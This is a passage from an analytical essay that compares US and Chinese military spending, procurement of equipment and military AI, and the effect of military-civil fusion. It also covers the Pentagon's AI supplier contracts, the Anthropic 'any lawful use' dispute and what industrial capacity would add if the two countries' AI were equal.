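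The United States also keeps some military spending outside its defence budget. The Department of Energy pays for nuclear weapons, the Department of Homeland Security for the Coast Guard, and the Department of Veterans Affairs for most veterans' benefits. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) calculates that such items make up about 30 per cent of defence spending in China and 31 to 36 per cent in the United States. It criticises a Heritage Foundation study for comparing an American figure that excluded research with a Chinese figure that included it.

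Currency conversion can change the result even more. Market exchange rates reflect the prices of things that countries trade. Soldiers' labour and barracks are not traded and cost less in a poorer country. A purchasing power parity (PPP) rate accounts for this by using the number of yuan that buys in China what one dollar buys in the United States.

China's official military budget for 2024 comes to $232 billion at the market rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The World Bank's PPP rate for the whole Chinese economy, based on 2017 prices, is 4.2 yuan to the dollar. At that rate the budget comes to $398 billion, or 71 per cent more, although it pays for the same soldiers and weapons.

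Different parts of a military budget need different rates for converting yuan to dollars. Fravel and colleagues compare an American sergeant who earns $2,730 a month with a Chinese sergeant who earns 7,300 yuan, which implies a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar for military labour. The economist Peter Robertson had earlier put that rate at 1.2, which makes the same payroll worth more than twice as much in dollars. The World Bank's rate for machinery and equipment is 9.3, so a yuan buys less equipment than the market rate suggests. China imports much of its advanced machinery and many components, and it pays extra because of trade barriers and the cost of learning to make them itself.

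Fravel and colleagues estimate China's military spending in 2024 at $471 billion, using separate conversion rates for personnel, operations and equipment and adding items outside the official budget. With newer World Bank data, they got $474 billion in War on the Rocks' *China's Defense Spending* (2024). Yerger and colleagues estimate about $500 billion for 2020. They argue that market exchange rates poorly reflect the cost of weapons that state-owned companies make at home and do not trade. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute put the figure for 2022 at $711 billion, close to the US defence budget of $742 billion, according to The Bulwark's *China's Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around*.

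| Estimate | Year | Chinese spending | Compared with US spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2024 | $232 billion | 28% |
| SIPRI | 2025 | $336 billion | 35% |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | $471 billion | 36% |
| Yerger and colleagues | 2020 | about $500 billion | 66% |
| Eaglen, in The Bulwark | 2022 | $711 billion | 96% |

Fravel and colleagues' figure for China is 40 per cent higher than SIPRI's, but the ratio to American spending is almost the same because they also add the items outside the US defence budget. This brings the American total to $1.3 trillion. They are right to count both sides alike, which makes their ratio more credible than the two higher ones. Their rate for equipment is less reliable because the World Bank's price surveys cover civilian machinery. A warship that Chinese welders build from Chinese steel may cost much less than that rate implies.

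The choice of exchange rate hardly affects the share of GDP that China spends on its military, because a PPP rate raises the dollar value of both China's GDP and its military spending. Only uncounted spending can raise the share much. The official budget for 2025 was about 1.25 per cent of GDP. If actual spending was 63 per cent higher, the top of the Pentagon's range, the share was about 2 per cent. To match the American 3.1 per cent, China's uncounted spending would have to be about one and a half times its official budget. Hindustan Times' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* reports that President Trump has written that China spends over $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies. That would be about a fifth of China's GDP.

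### Who buys more equipment

The strongest evidence for Amodei's premise about capital is an estimate of spending on military equipment. In December 2026 the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*). According to the Hindustan Times, the consultancy says China's lead began in 2022, when it was about $3 billion.

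The $158 billion is an estimate of what it would cost the United States to procure systems comparable to China's, according to Jackie Deal, the consultancy's founder. The study did not convert China's actual spending into dollars.

China can come out ahead in such a comparison, despite its smaller budget, because it spends a larger share on equipment and pays lower prices. In 2024 its official budget was 28 per cent of the Pentagon's $825 billion. China reported to the United Nations that equipment took 42.4 per cent of its military spending that year, up from 37 per cent in 2020. That share of the official budget is about 710 billion yuan, or $98 billion at the market rate. The consultancy's figures imply that the Pentagon spent about $152 billion on procurement, or 18 per cent of its budget. Because of its larger equipment share, China spent about 65 per cent as much as the Pentagon on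 equipment, compared with 28 per cent overall. Lower prices must account for the rest, which means that what China bought for $98 billion would have cost the United States $158 billion, or 1.6 times as much.

This breakdown is rough. China's equipment figure includes some research, which the Pentagon budgets separately, so the difference in prices may be larger. Purchases outside the official budget would make the difference smaller.

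The Pentagon spends a low share of its budget on equipment partly because it spends so much on operations, maintenance and civilian staff. It also spends heavily on developing weapons it has yet to buy in quantity. CNAS, an American think tank, calls this a "developmental cul-de-sac" and recommends that future budgets emphasise procurement (CNAS 2025). Some of this development work will produce stronger forces later, so comparing procurement alone understates the American effort.

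Pricing one country's weapons at another's costs is known to inflate the estimate of the first country's spending, because countries tend to buy more of what they can make cheaply. If missiles are cheap in China and expensive in the United States, China will buy many of them, and American prices will then give those missiles a great deal of weight in the estimate. Pricing American purchases at Chinese prices would inflate American spending instead. The estimate of Chinese spending would also rise if American shipyards became more expensive, even if China bought nothing more.

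The result also depends on which American weapons the analysts compared with Chinese ones. If the PLA paid $98 billion for equipment worth $158 billion, the implied exchange rate is about 4.5 yuan to the dollar, so a yuan buys twice as much as it does at the World Bank's rate for machinery. Ships and missiles may be that cheap in China. But if the analysts treated Chinese systems as equal to better American ones, the equipment is worth less than $158 billion.

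Company accounts also fit poorly with the consultancy's statement that PLA spending "accelerated". SIPRI found that the revenues of China's top military companies fell 10 per cent in 2024, while those of American ones rose 3.8 per cent, according to BusinessWorld. Nan Tian of SIPRI said corruption allegations had led China to postpone or cancel major arms contracts that year (Taipei Times, 2025). The PLA may still have received many weapons in 2024 that it had ordered earlier. SIPRI saw no sign that the anti-corruption campaign put new limits on military spending in 2025.

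The estimate is good evidence that the two countries now buy roughly similar amounts of equipment, whereas China used to buy far less. It doesn't reliably show which buys more, because an error of 4 per cent would reverse the order. The consultancy's figures put China's combined lead over the three years at no more than about $15 billion, which is small compared with the value of the ships, aircraft and missiles that the United States built up when it was buying far more than China.

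### Budgets for military AI

The latest US budget request would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that took over an earlier programme to field cheap drones, from roughly $225 million in 2026 to about $54 billion in 2027. Fox News explains in *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* that the new figure covers procurement, research, training and upkeep across several branches of the armed forces. The 240-fold increase therefore overstates how much US spending on autonomous weapons would grow. Edwards (2026), in *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*, puts the whole request for drones and defences against them at more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level, so the United States was already spending about $25 billion a year in this area.

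Pentagon officials said the vast bulk of the new money was for applying technology that exists today, according to Newsmax, so most of it would not go to AI research. Much of it would pay for airframes, motors and explosives, and some of the drones may need little AI.

Congress may not provide the money either. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, so most of the increase seems to depend on the reconciliation bill, which was already in trouble. The Senate Appropriations Committee added money for drones and counter-drone technology to the regular budget, but it also complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

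The best-known estimate for the PLA is much smaller and older. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated from 2020 purchasing records that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. This estimate isn't comparable with the American $54 billion, because the two figures are seven years apart and the American one includes whole drones and their upkeep.

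No outsider can work out from public accounts what China currently spends on military AI. China reports one total for equipment and does not list what it buys. Even a list of purchases would not show AI spending separately, because a missile's price includes the software that guides it. Other ministries, universities, companies and military-civil fusion investment funds also pay for some of the research. The PLA can also download an open-weight model for free, in which case its budget includes only the chips and staff needed to run it.

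Some very high figures can still be ruled out. If China spent about $98 billion on equipment in 2024, a $54 billion programme would have taken more than half of that, in a year when the PLA was also buying warships, aircraft and missiles. China probably spends less on autonomous weapons, in dollars, than the United States has requested. It might spend as much as the United States does now, and could get more drones for the same money because they are cheaper to make in China.

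### When private capital counts as military potential

Private companies pay for most AI development in both countries, and American investors invest far more than Chinese ones. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures exclude the larger sums that firms such as Google and Microsoft spend on their own data centres.

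Chinese state funding makes up some of the difference. According to a later Stanford estimate cited by the Hindustan Times, Chinese government funds invested roughly $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages just under $8 billion a year, though the yearly amount was probably higher towards the end. Adding $8 billion to China's private investment in 2024 still leaves the United States ahead by more than six to one. Much of this money buys compute, where the American lead is similar or larger.

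Private investment helps an armed force most directly when it funds something the force can then use cheaply. Suppose a company spends $5 billion developing a model and the armed forces pay $100 million a year for access. The defence budget records only the $100 million, but the forces can use a model that cost $5 billion to develop. Military AI budgets therefore understate the resources both armed forces can draw on, probably more so for the United States, where private investment is larger.

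One country's spending on AI can also benefit another country's military. Chinese companies that distil American models get some of the results of American investment without paying for it, and the PLA can buy the models they make. Investment in a model whose weights are published helps every armed force that can run it.

A data centre also counts as military potential if the government could take it over for military work in a crisis. Chinese companies rent much of their computing power in Malaysia and Singapore, where the Chinese government cannot requisition it and the US government may be able to cut it off. In a war, China could therefore lose a large part of the computing power its companies use in peacetime.

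Other AI investment has little military value. Neither advertising a chatbot nor a high share price strengthens the armed forces. Private investment can also make military work more expensive. The Department of Defense notes that the PLA has to compete with better-paid civilian jobs for science and engineering graduates, which raises its personnel costs.

Amodei's premise is therefore weaker for AI than for armed forces in general. China would have to redirect a many times larger share of its private AI investment to match a given American sum. If the US government drew on 5 per cent of American private AI investment at the 2024 level, China would need nearly 60 per cent of its own to match it.

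### China's room to spend more

China could afford to spend a much larger share of its resources on its military. Wuthnow (2024), in *Getting to World Class*, expects the PLA's modernisation to stay on track even if the economy is weak, partly because China's defence burden is far smaller than America's is today or the Soviet Union's was during the Cold War. According to CSIS, military spending was 5.1 per cent of government spending in China in 2025, compared with 8.3 per cent in the United States.

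If China had spent the American share of 3.1 per cent in 2025, its military spending would have been about $610 billion instead of $336 billion, which is still only 64 per cent of the American total at market rates. To match that total, China would have needed a share of 4.8 per cent. Matching American purchases of equipment would take much less, and if the Long Term Strategy Group is right, China has already done so with a share of 1.7 per cent. That finding is the best reason to take Amodei's premise seriously, because a government that can buy as much equipment as its rival at so low a share could spend much more.

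China would have to fund any increase in military spending from a budget already under strain. China's Ministry of Finance (2026) reports that general revenue and income from land sales have both fallen, that interest payments will keep rising, and that balancing the budget is getting harder. China budgeted 1.78 trillion yuan for defence in 2025 and spent 4.34 trillion on education, so doubling the defence budget would cost about two-fifths as much as public spending on education. The Department of Defense cites forecasts that China's economic growth will slow to 3 or 4 per cent by 2030, which may slow the growth of the defence budget even if the military share stays the same.

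Forecasters do not expect Chinese defence spending to surge. The defence publisher Janes projects a total of nearly $418 billion in 2030, according to Nishanth P and Sankar in *China announces defence budget increase of 7%*. That is less than half of what the United States spent in 2025.

The United States also has room to spend more. The Senate committee recommended 3.22 per cent of GDP, which it notes is well below the Cold War average. Trump's full request of $1.5 trillion would be about 4.5 per cent. To match it at market exchange rates, China would have to spend about 7.6 per cent of its 2025 GDP, roughly the share that Russia spent that year while fighting in Ukraine.

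## How far each state can put researchers and companies to military work

Amodei thought China could direct more talent and focus, as well as capital, to military use. He did not define focus, but presumably meant the power to set a military goal and have researchers, universities and companies work towards it. China has a national policy for this, called military-civil fusion. The US government mostly has to offer contracts, which companies can turn down.

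### Where AI researchers train and work

China educates more of the world's leading AI researchers than any other country, but more of these researchers work in the United States than in China. MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank, traced the careers of researchers whose papers the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2022, whom it treated as roughly the top fifth of the field. It found that 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 28 per cent worked in China and 42 per cent in the United States. The share working in China had risen from 11 per cent in 2019. Among the best 2 per cent of researchers, 12 per cent worked in China and 57 per cent in the United States.

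Chinese researchers who emigrated have mostly stayed abroad. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. China's gains therefore probably come from younger people who never left.

The Chinese government has little power over researchers in California, but the Pentagon cannot put most of them on secret projects either, because a security clearance generally requires US citizenship. Immigration therefore helps the United States more with models than with weapons. A Chinese citizen at an American AI company can improve a model that the Pentagon then buys, but usually cannot help fit it into a missile.

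Conference authors are also a small and unusual group. Ordinary software and electronics engineers, who rarely publish at NeurIPS, do most of the work of building AI into weapons and command systems. China's advantage in numbers is probably larger among these engineers than among conference authors.

### How military-civil fusion works

Chinese leaders have tried to connect civilian and military industry for decades. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms companies to make civilian goods too, as McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) recount in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. In 2007 Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion, which puts more weight on civilian firms and universities supplying the armed forces. CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* traces how the new term replaced "civil-military integration" in five-year plans and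 academic writing.

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. Two years later the Communist Party set up a central commission to run it, with Xi as director, and the provinces then set up their own.

American officials have often described military-civil fusion as a legal duty. In January 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law" (Martinson 2026, *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*). Some Chinese laws give the state wide powers. The intelligence law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the mobilisation law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian resources after it has ordered a mobilisation. A draft law on fusion itself has circulated since 2018, but the government has not published it (Liao and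 Arostegui 2026, *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*). Pompeo was probably right that a Chinese company could not refuse a direct order for long, but that does not mean every company routinely hands over its technology.

A narrower duty, to report software flaws, could matter for AI. Anthropic's 2026 paper assumes that the Party would have had first access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview if a Chinese company had built it. Jeffrey Ding, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, sees some validity in this assumption because China regulates how companies handle and report such flaws. He also cites a study that found it unclear whom the rules cover and how serious a flaw must be before anyone has to report it.

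In peacetime, many Chinese companies that want military work cannot get it. A private firm needs licences, must follow strict secrecy rules and gets weak protection for its inventions. Liao and Arostegui say the government had approved only about 2,000 civilian firms as defence suppliers by 2019, and that many "private" suppliers are really subsidiaries of state conglomerates. One such supplier, which acted as a purchasing agent for a PLA unit, was involved in a major leak of secrets in 2024.

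The Chinese government has tried to make it easier for private firms to sell to the military. In 2016 it published a list of defence sectors in which it wanted private bidders, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US*. The PLA also opened online purchasing sites and published catalogues of the equipment it wanted. By 2022 the government had more than 30 industrial bases where civilian firms could get tax breaks and subsidies for joining the defence supply chain. The newspaper concluded in 2025 that private firms were at last becoming important in defence procurement, although red tape, corruption and American sanctions still held them back.

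The drone maker Sichuan Tengden shows how the policy is meant to work. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi soon invested heavily in it. Tengden then sold the PLA's missile force the TB-001, a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. So the policy can work, but private firms are still new to selling the PLA complete weapons.

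Universities are the oldest part of China's system. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, which work closely with the PLA. One teaches courses on target recognition and intelligent rocket systems. Another lists 59 research institutes, including one for AI.

### What happened to the policy after 2019

Xi seems to have last used the term "military-civil fusion" in public in 2019, and it does not appear in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Martinson argues that China kept the policy but dropped the term because it had begun to attract American sanctions. The fusion commissions in Shandong and Hainan were still active in 2025. An appendix to Guangdong's previous five-year plan mentions a separate plan for fusion, which the province never released. A joint laboratory of the Chinese navy's submarine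 academy and a civilian marine institute removed the term from its name and continued the same research. This is good evidence that fusion continues, although a provincial commission can exist for years without achieving much.

China's 15th Five Year Plan has a chapter on military-civil fusion under another name, "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". *National Strategic Integration and the Building of China's Strategic Power* (Cheung, 2023) describes this idea as bigger and bolder than fusion because it tries to join the most strategic parts of the economy, technology and national security. In the English version, Euclera's *15th Five Year Plan*, the chapter promises common standards for military and civilian goods and a better channel for bringing civilian science into the armed forces. It also requires all major infrastructure to meet defence needs and calls for more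 capacity to mobilise the country for war.

*New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, by Tang, compares China's new five-year plan with earlier ones. The new plan includes "green channels", fast routes for civilian technology into military programmes, which Tang sees as an admission that the ordinary routes are blocked. The PLA's own newspaper warned in 2019 that civilian participation was slow or stalling in some regions, and in 2025 the authorities were still adjusting the certificates that firms need. Tang also notes that the government has begun to back its plans with specific regulations, and thinks Chinese capabilities could exceed current expectations if it carries them out.

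Martinson distrusts this way of reading the plans. The 13th plan had a section on maritime rights, the 14th left it out and the 15th restored it, yet China put more pressure on the Philippines than ever during the 14th. His warning applies mainly to conclusions drawn from what a plan omits, whereas Tang is pessimistic because of what the plans keep repeating. A government has little reason to announce the same reform every five years if it has worked.

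*Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024) argues that military-civil fusion has helped the PLA field weapons that exploit American weaknesses, and that it concentrates the power to mobilise resources. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025) also credits it with speeding up the PLA's modernisation. But China's military spending rose by 62 per cent over roughly the same years, and much of the progress might have come from the money alone.

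Liao and Arostegui grant that research has benefited, and name AI, hypersonic weapons and drone swarms as results. But they criticise the ten state conglomerates that dominate the arms industry. The heads of these conglomerates rank as vice-ministers, which gives them influence over the officials who are supposed to supervise them, and the companies' contracts often have vague specifications and flexible deadlines. The PLA's factory inspectors are also in a weak position. By 2022 about 80 per cent of them were civilians, many hired straight from private companies and unfamiliar with military rules.

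Military-civil fusion may work better in AI than in shipbuilding or aircraft engines. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a US congressional commission that fusion's results were uneven, but better in emerging industries than in the traditional defence sectors. The state conglomerates have had less time to take over new industries, and much of the best work there starts in civilian companies.

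### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The PLA publishes notices when it awards some of its contracts. McFaul and colleagues, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 such notices related to AI from 2023 and 2024. They searched for keywords, then used language models to sort the notices and extract the winners, bidders and prices, and checked a subset by hand. Their broad definition of AI covers language models and drones, but also logistics systems and virtual-reality trainers.

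In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study looks closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries' contracts as their parent organisations'.

| Type of winner | Organisations | Contracts | Total of published prices | Average published price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
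| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The number of contracts for state-owned companies is an estimate from their average price and the share of their notices that give one.

Companies that appear to be private won nearly half of these contracts but only 26 per cent of the money, while state companies took 63 per cent. Eleven of the 15 most frequent winners were state companies or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes military radars and command systems, won 90. Only one company in the private category, iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more. It is a speech-recognition firm whose former parent helped build China's surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet.

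Most of the private winners are small, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. Of these, 73 started between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting military-civil fusion. China's technology sector was also booming in those years, so the policy may not be why these companies were founded, and McFaul and colleagues do not claim that it is.

The private group includes every company that does not report state ownership on its own website, but Chinese firms often have hidden or informal ties to the state. When iFlytek sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, for example, the buyers were iFlytek executives. The group's count of 243 companies is therefore an upper limit on how many are truly private.

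Civilian universities won more work than one might expect. Institutions outside the Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences received 224 of the 423 research contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for testing drones. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, 22 were either rated medium or low risk by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which tracks military ties, or missing from its list. One unlisted university, Beijing University of Technology, won a contract for hardware that helps swarms navigate.

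McFaul and colleagues also find that private firms won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, close to the 63 per cent for state companies, and take this as a sign of real competition. The comparison is weak because it includes only organisations that won at least twice, which leaves out the 2,229 of 3,789 bidders that won nothing. Each notice also lists only the three most competitive bidders. Private firms that the rules kept from bidding would not appear in these figures either.

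The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, or about $268 million a year. That is a sixth of the $1.6 billion a year that CSET had estimated from 2020 purchasing records. The total is probably lower because the study contains no secret contracts and so misses large and sensitive purchases. PLA spending on AI has almost certainly not collapsed since 2020, as the PLA published a fifth more of these notices from May to December 2024 than in the same months of 2023. The public contracts the study does cover may also be unusual, since companies often take small public jobs to qualify for larger secret ones with better margins.

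An award notice records that the PLA chose a supplier, and sometimes the price, but not whether the product arrived, whether it worked or whether any unit uses it. Requests for proposals and trials are more informative about what the PLA wants. Nobody has published a matching collection of American contracts. The study therefore supports the claim that many civilian organisations in China do military AI work, but not that more do so than in the United States.

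### Ding's comparison of the two countries

Ding has made that comparison. In his newsletter, he quotes Amodei's sentence about talent, capital and focus and says his research "thoroughly debunks" it. His main evidence is a paper on civil-military integration, which he described in May 2026 as forthcoming in the journal *Security Studies*.

The paper treats integration as the sharing of technology, facilities, people and money between defence and commercial industry. Ding scores countries from 1 to 4 on these four channels, and the American score is nearly three times China's. As a check, he applies the measure to the Soviet Union, where secrecy cut the arms industry off from the civilian economy. A sound measure should place the Soviet system far below the American one. This is a fairly easy test, though, because the measure only has to distinguish two extremes.

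For technology, Ding counts the civilian patents that defence patents cite. The figure is about 9.3 in the United States and 2.9 in China, which suggests that American weapons designers draw much more on civilian inventions. Patent law may explain part of the difference. American applicants must disclose the relevant earlier inventions they know about, so American patents tend to have long lists of citations.

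Of the graduates that state arms companies hired from 29 leading Chinese universities, 75 per cent came from the Seven Sons. This may mean that fusion has not opened up China's talent, but the Seven Sons specialise in aircraft, ships and weapons, and arms companies anywhere would hire heavily from such schools. AI also appears more open than the arms industry as a whole, since the Seven Sons won only 114 of the 423 research contracts (27 per cent) in CSET's sample of contract notices.

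Ding compares funding using the American government's research grants to small businesses and China's fusion funds, which invest state-backed capital in companies. The two are hard to compare because a grant pays for research and leaves the company its shares, while a fund invests for a return and may prefer firms that already have sales. A fund's announced size is also a target, and the amount that reaches companies can be much lower. Facilities, such as shipyards that build both merchant ships and warships, are the channel where China might be expected to do best.

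Some basic facts remain uncertain, including how many Chinese companies take part in military work. Ding gives a figure of 22,000 approved civilian suppliers, 11 times the number that Liao and Arostegui report for 2019, though the two figures may well count different things.

Ding's data are old for such a fast-moving field, and they describe peacetime. His score also can't be used as a multiplier of military output, because the numbers from 1 to 4 only rank countries, and the distances between them have no fixed meaning. If the same scale ran from 0 to 3, scores of 3 and 1 would become 2 and 0, and the ratio between them would change from three to infinity without any change in the facts. The scores therefore don't show that China gets a third as much military value from its civilian economy, or that it would have to put in three times as much to match the United States.

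Saying that Ding's paper "debunks" Amodei's claim is also too strong, because the two address different questions. Ding writes in summary that China lags in the "efficient use" of common technologies, facilities and personnel, while Amodei's claim was about how much China could direct to military use. Both could be right, since a government might move a very large number of engineers into weapons work and waste many of them. In the model of military build-up, Ding's finding bears on conversion efficiency and Amodei's claim on resources and military share. A commanding lead depends on the product of all three, so Ding's evidence does weaken Amodei's conclusion.

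### How the Pentagon gets AI from companies

The US armed forces get their most capable AI models from private companies under contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which shows that the leading American companies were willing to work for the military. The combined maximum of $800 million is more than the total of all the published prices in CSET's two years of PLA notices. However, the Pentagon may spend less than the maximum, and the comparison leaves out the PLA's secret contracts.

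In January 2026 the Pentagon, also now called the Department of War, set out to use much more AI. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, followed by a speech from Defense Secretary Hegseth. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy requires officials to remove "blockers" to sharing data within the department. Officials must also write permission for "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. According to ExecutiveGov, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, promised to match the speed of the American AI industry and bring in the best talent.

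Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over the words "any lawful use". AI companies usually set rules for what customers may do with their models, but under this wording a supplier cannot forbid anything the law allows. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the armed forces may do. Levin's *AI and the DOD* recounts that the Pentagon barred itself and its contractors from using Anthropic's products, and that Anthropic sued. It adds that the products were hard to remove from classified networks.

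The Pentagon soon announced agreements for classified work with other suppliers, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, all of which accepted "lawful operational use", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Some mainly supply chips or computing power, but several make frontier models.

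Employees have sometimes limited what their companies would do for the military. In 2018 several thousand Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that analyses drone footage. Some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon lost one supplier for some years, but other companies took over the project, and by 2026 Google was on the Pentagon's list for classified work.

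The White House has since combined encouragement with pressure. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for close partnerships with industry so that national security staff get the most advanced models "without delay". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. An order from the same week asks developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review before release. The memorandum bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of US citizens. That may reassure some companies, but it would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, which was about lawful uses.

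### Whether orders or contracts produce better work

A government can take over chips and models more easily than it can compel good research. Chips run just as fast for the PLA if their owner objects, and a copied model works as well as the original. An official can make engineers come to work but has trouble telling whether they are doing their best, because most research fails even when people try hard, and a reluctant team's failures look much like anyone else's. If a government orders 50% more people into military work and average output per person falls by a third, total output stays the same.

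People can do good work even when they are forced to do it. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed the Tu-2, a successful bomber of the Second World War, while he was a prisoner of the secret police. But the Soviet state could easily test whether a bomber flew well. A state could similarly order people to build AI that finds software flaws or recognises tanks, because it can measure the results. It would be harder to make them build AI that gives commanders good advice, because that advice is hard to test before a war.

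Most of the evidence on China shows the government buying military work rather than compelling it. Thousands of organisations bid on the PLA's notices because the work pays, brings subsidies and can lead to more contracts. Companies that want the contracts don't need to be ordered to do the work, and an order wouldn't help those that fail to get a licence. Xi's tight political control may even hinder this work. Liao and Arostegui argue that his campaigns for loyalty and against corruption discourage the risk-taking that a modern armed force needs, and that the worst inefficiencies come from the Party's own methods. The purges reached the head of the PLA's equipment department and several industry executives, which probably distracted their organisations.

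The US government can also compel companies. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950 it can make them give priority to contracts that national defence requires, and its treatment of Anthropic shows that it can punish a company for refusing its terms. But the two countries differ in how a company can respond. Anthropic refused publicly, took the government to court and went on selling to other customers. No Chinese AI company is known to have done anything similar. In a crisis, the Chinese government could therefore probably redirect unwilling companies faster than the US government could, and this ability would not be visible in peacetime measurements. This is the best argument for Amodei's premise about focus, though it concerns only what China could do.

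Much military AI work does not require the model developer's consent. The PLA can download any open-weight model and adapt it with its own staff or with one of the small contractors in CSET's sample. The US armed forces cannot do this with the best American models, because their makers do not publish the weights. Consent will matter more in China if its developers withhold more of their best models, as some have begun to do.

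How much a company's refusal hurts the Pentagon depends on how good the next supplier is. As long as several American companies are ahead of the best Chinese one, US forces can lose the leading model and still have a better one than the PLA. AI parity would remove much of that margin. If the best Chinese model were as good as the best American one, and the American company refused the Pentagon's terms, US forces would have to use a weaker model than the PLA's unless another American company had caught up.

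## What industrial capacity adds when AI is equal

Amodei named China's large industrial base as one factor that could put it ahead once the two countries had equal AI. Two countries with equally good AI can, in principle, design equally good weapons, so neither gains much of an advantage from its designs. The country that builds, repairs and replaces weapons faster then has the advantage, which grows the longer a war lasts.

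Suppose country A starts a war with 10,000 missiles and makes 100 a month, while country B starts with 4,000 and makes 500 a month. If each fires 1,000 a month, A runs out after about 11 months and B after 8. If each fires only 700 a month, A lasts nearly 17 months and B lasts 20. The rate of production therefore matters more, relative to the initial stockpile, in a long war than in a short, intense one.

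Cheap drones increase the military advantage of mass production. A $300 quadcopter with an explosive tied to it has become the defining weapon of Ukraine's war with Russia, according to Scripps News' *US seeks Chinese rare earth guarantees to fuel American drone dominance*. One interceptor for the American Patriot air-defence system costs $3.9 million, Small Wars Journal reports, as much as 13,000 of those quadcopters. A military can therefore afford to lose far more drones than missiles, as long as its factories can replace them. AI could add to this advantage, because most small attack drones still need a pilot each, and the supply of trained pilots limits how many can fly at once. If software flies them, factory output becomes the main limit, and numbers count for more in battle, as Lanchester's law also suggests.

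However, a country with few factories could use AI to design weapons that are easy to make from the parts it has. Experience in making camera drones would also be less useful in a western Pacific war. Small quadcopters fly a few tens of kilometres at most, so such a war would need larger and more expensive drones.

### A small attack drone, part by part

The Pentagon is trying to create an American supply of first-person-view drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. Its Drone Dominance Program guarantees $1.1 billion in purchases of more than 200,000 small attack drones, according to LB.ua's *Жорсткіший за NDAA* (2026), a Ukrainian analysis of the programme. American law already bars the armed forces from using many Chinese parts. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* explains that the programme's own rules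 are stricter and tighten every six months until August 2027.

Design is probably the step that AI parity changes least. A drone's basic layout is simple, and hobbyists and companies have published much of the flight software for anyone to use.

The motors are much harder to obtain. They need strong magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and China makes about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth metals and magnets, according to Scripps News. Since August 2026, companies in the programme have had to use motors assembled outside China, and from February 2027 the magnets must come from elsewhere too. American factories cannot yet get enough of these magnets outside China, so China could stop production by refusing export licences. Scripps News reports that the US government has asked China to guarantee long-term licences, and has quietly offered in return to keep waiving its ban on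 Chinese consumer drones.

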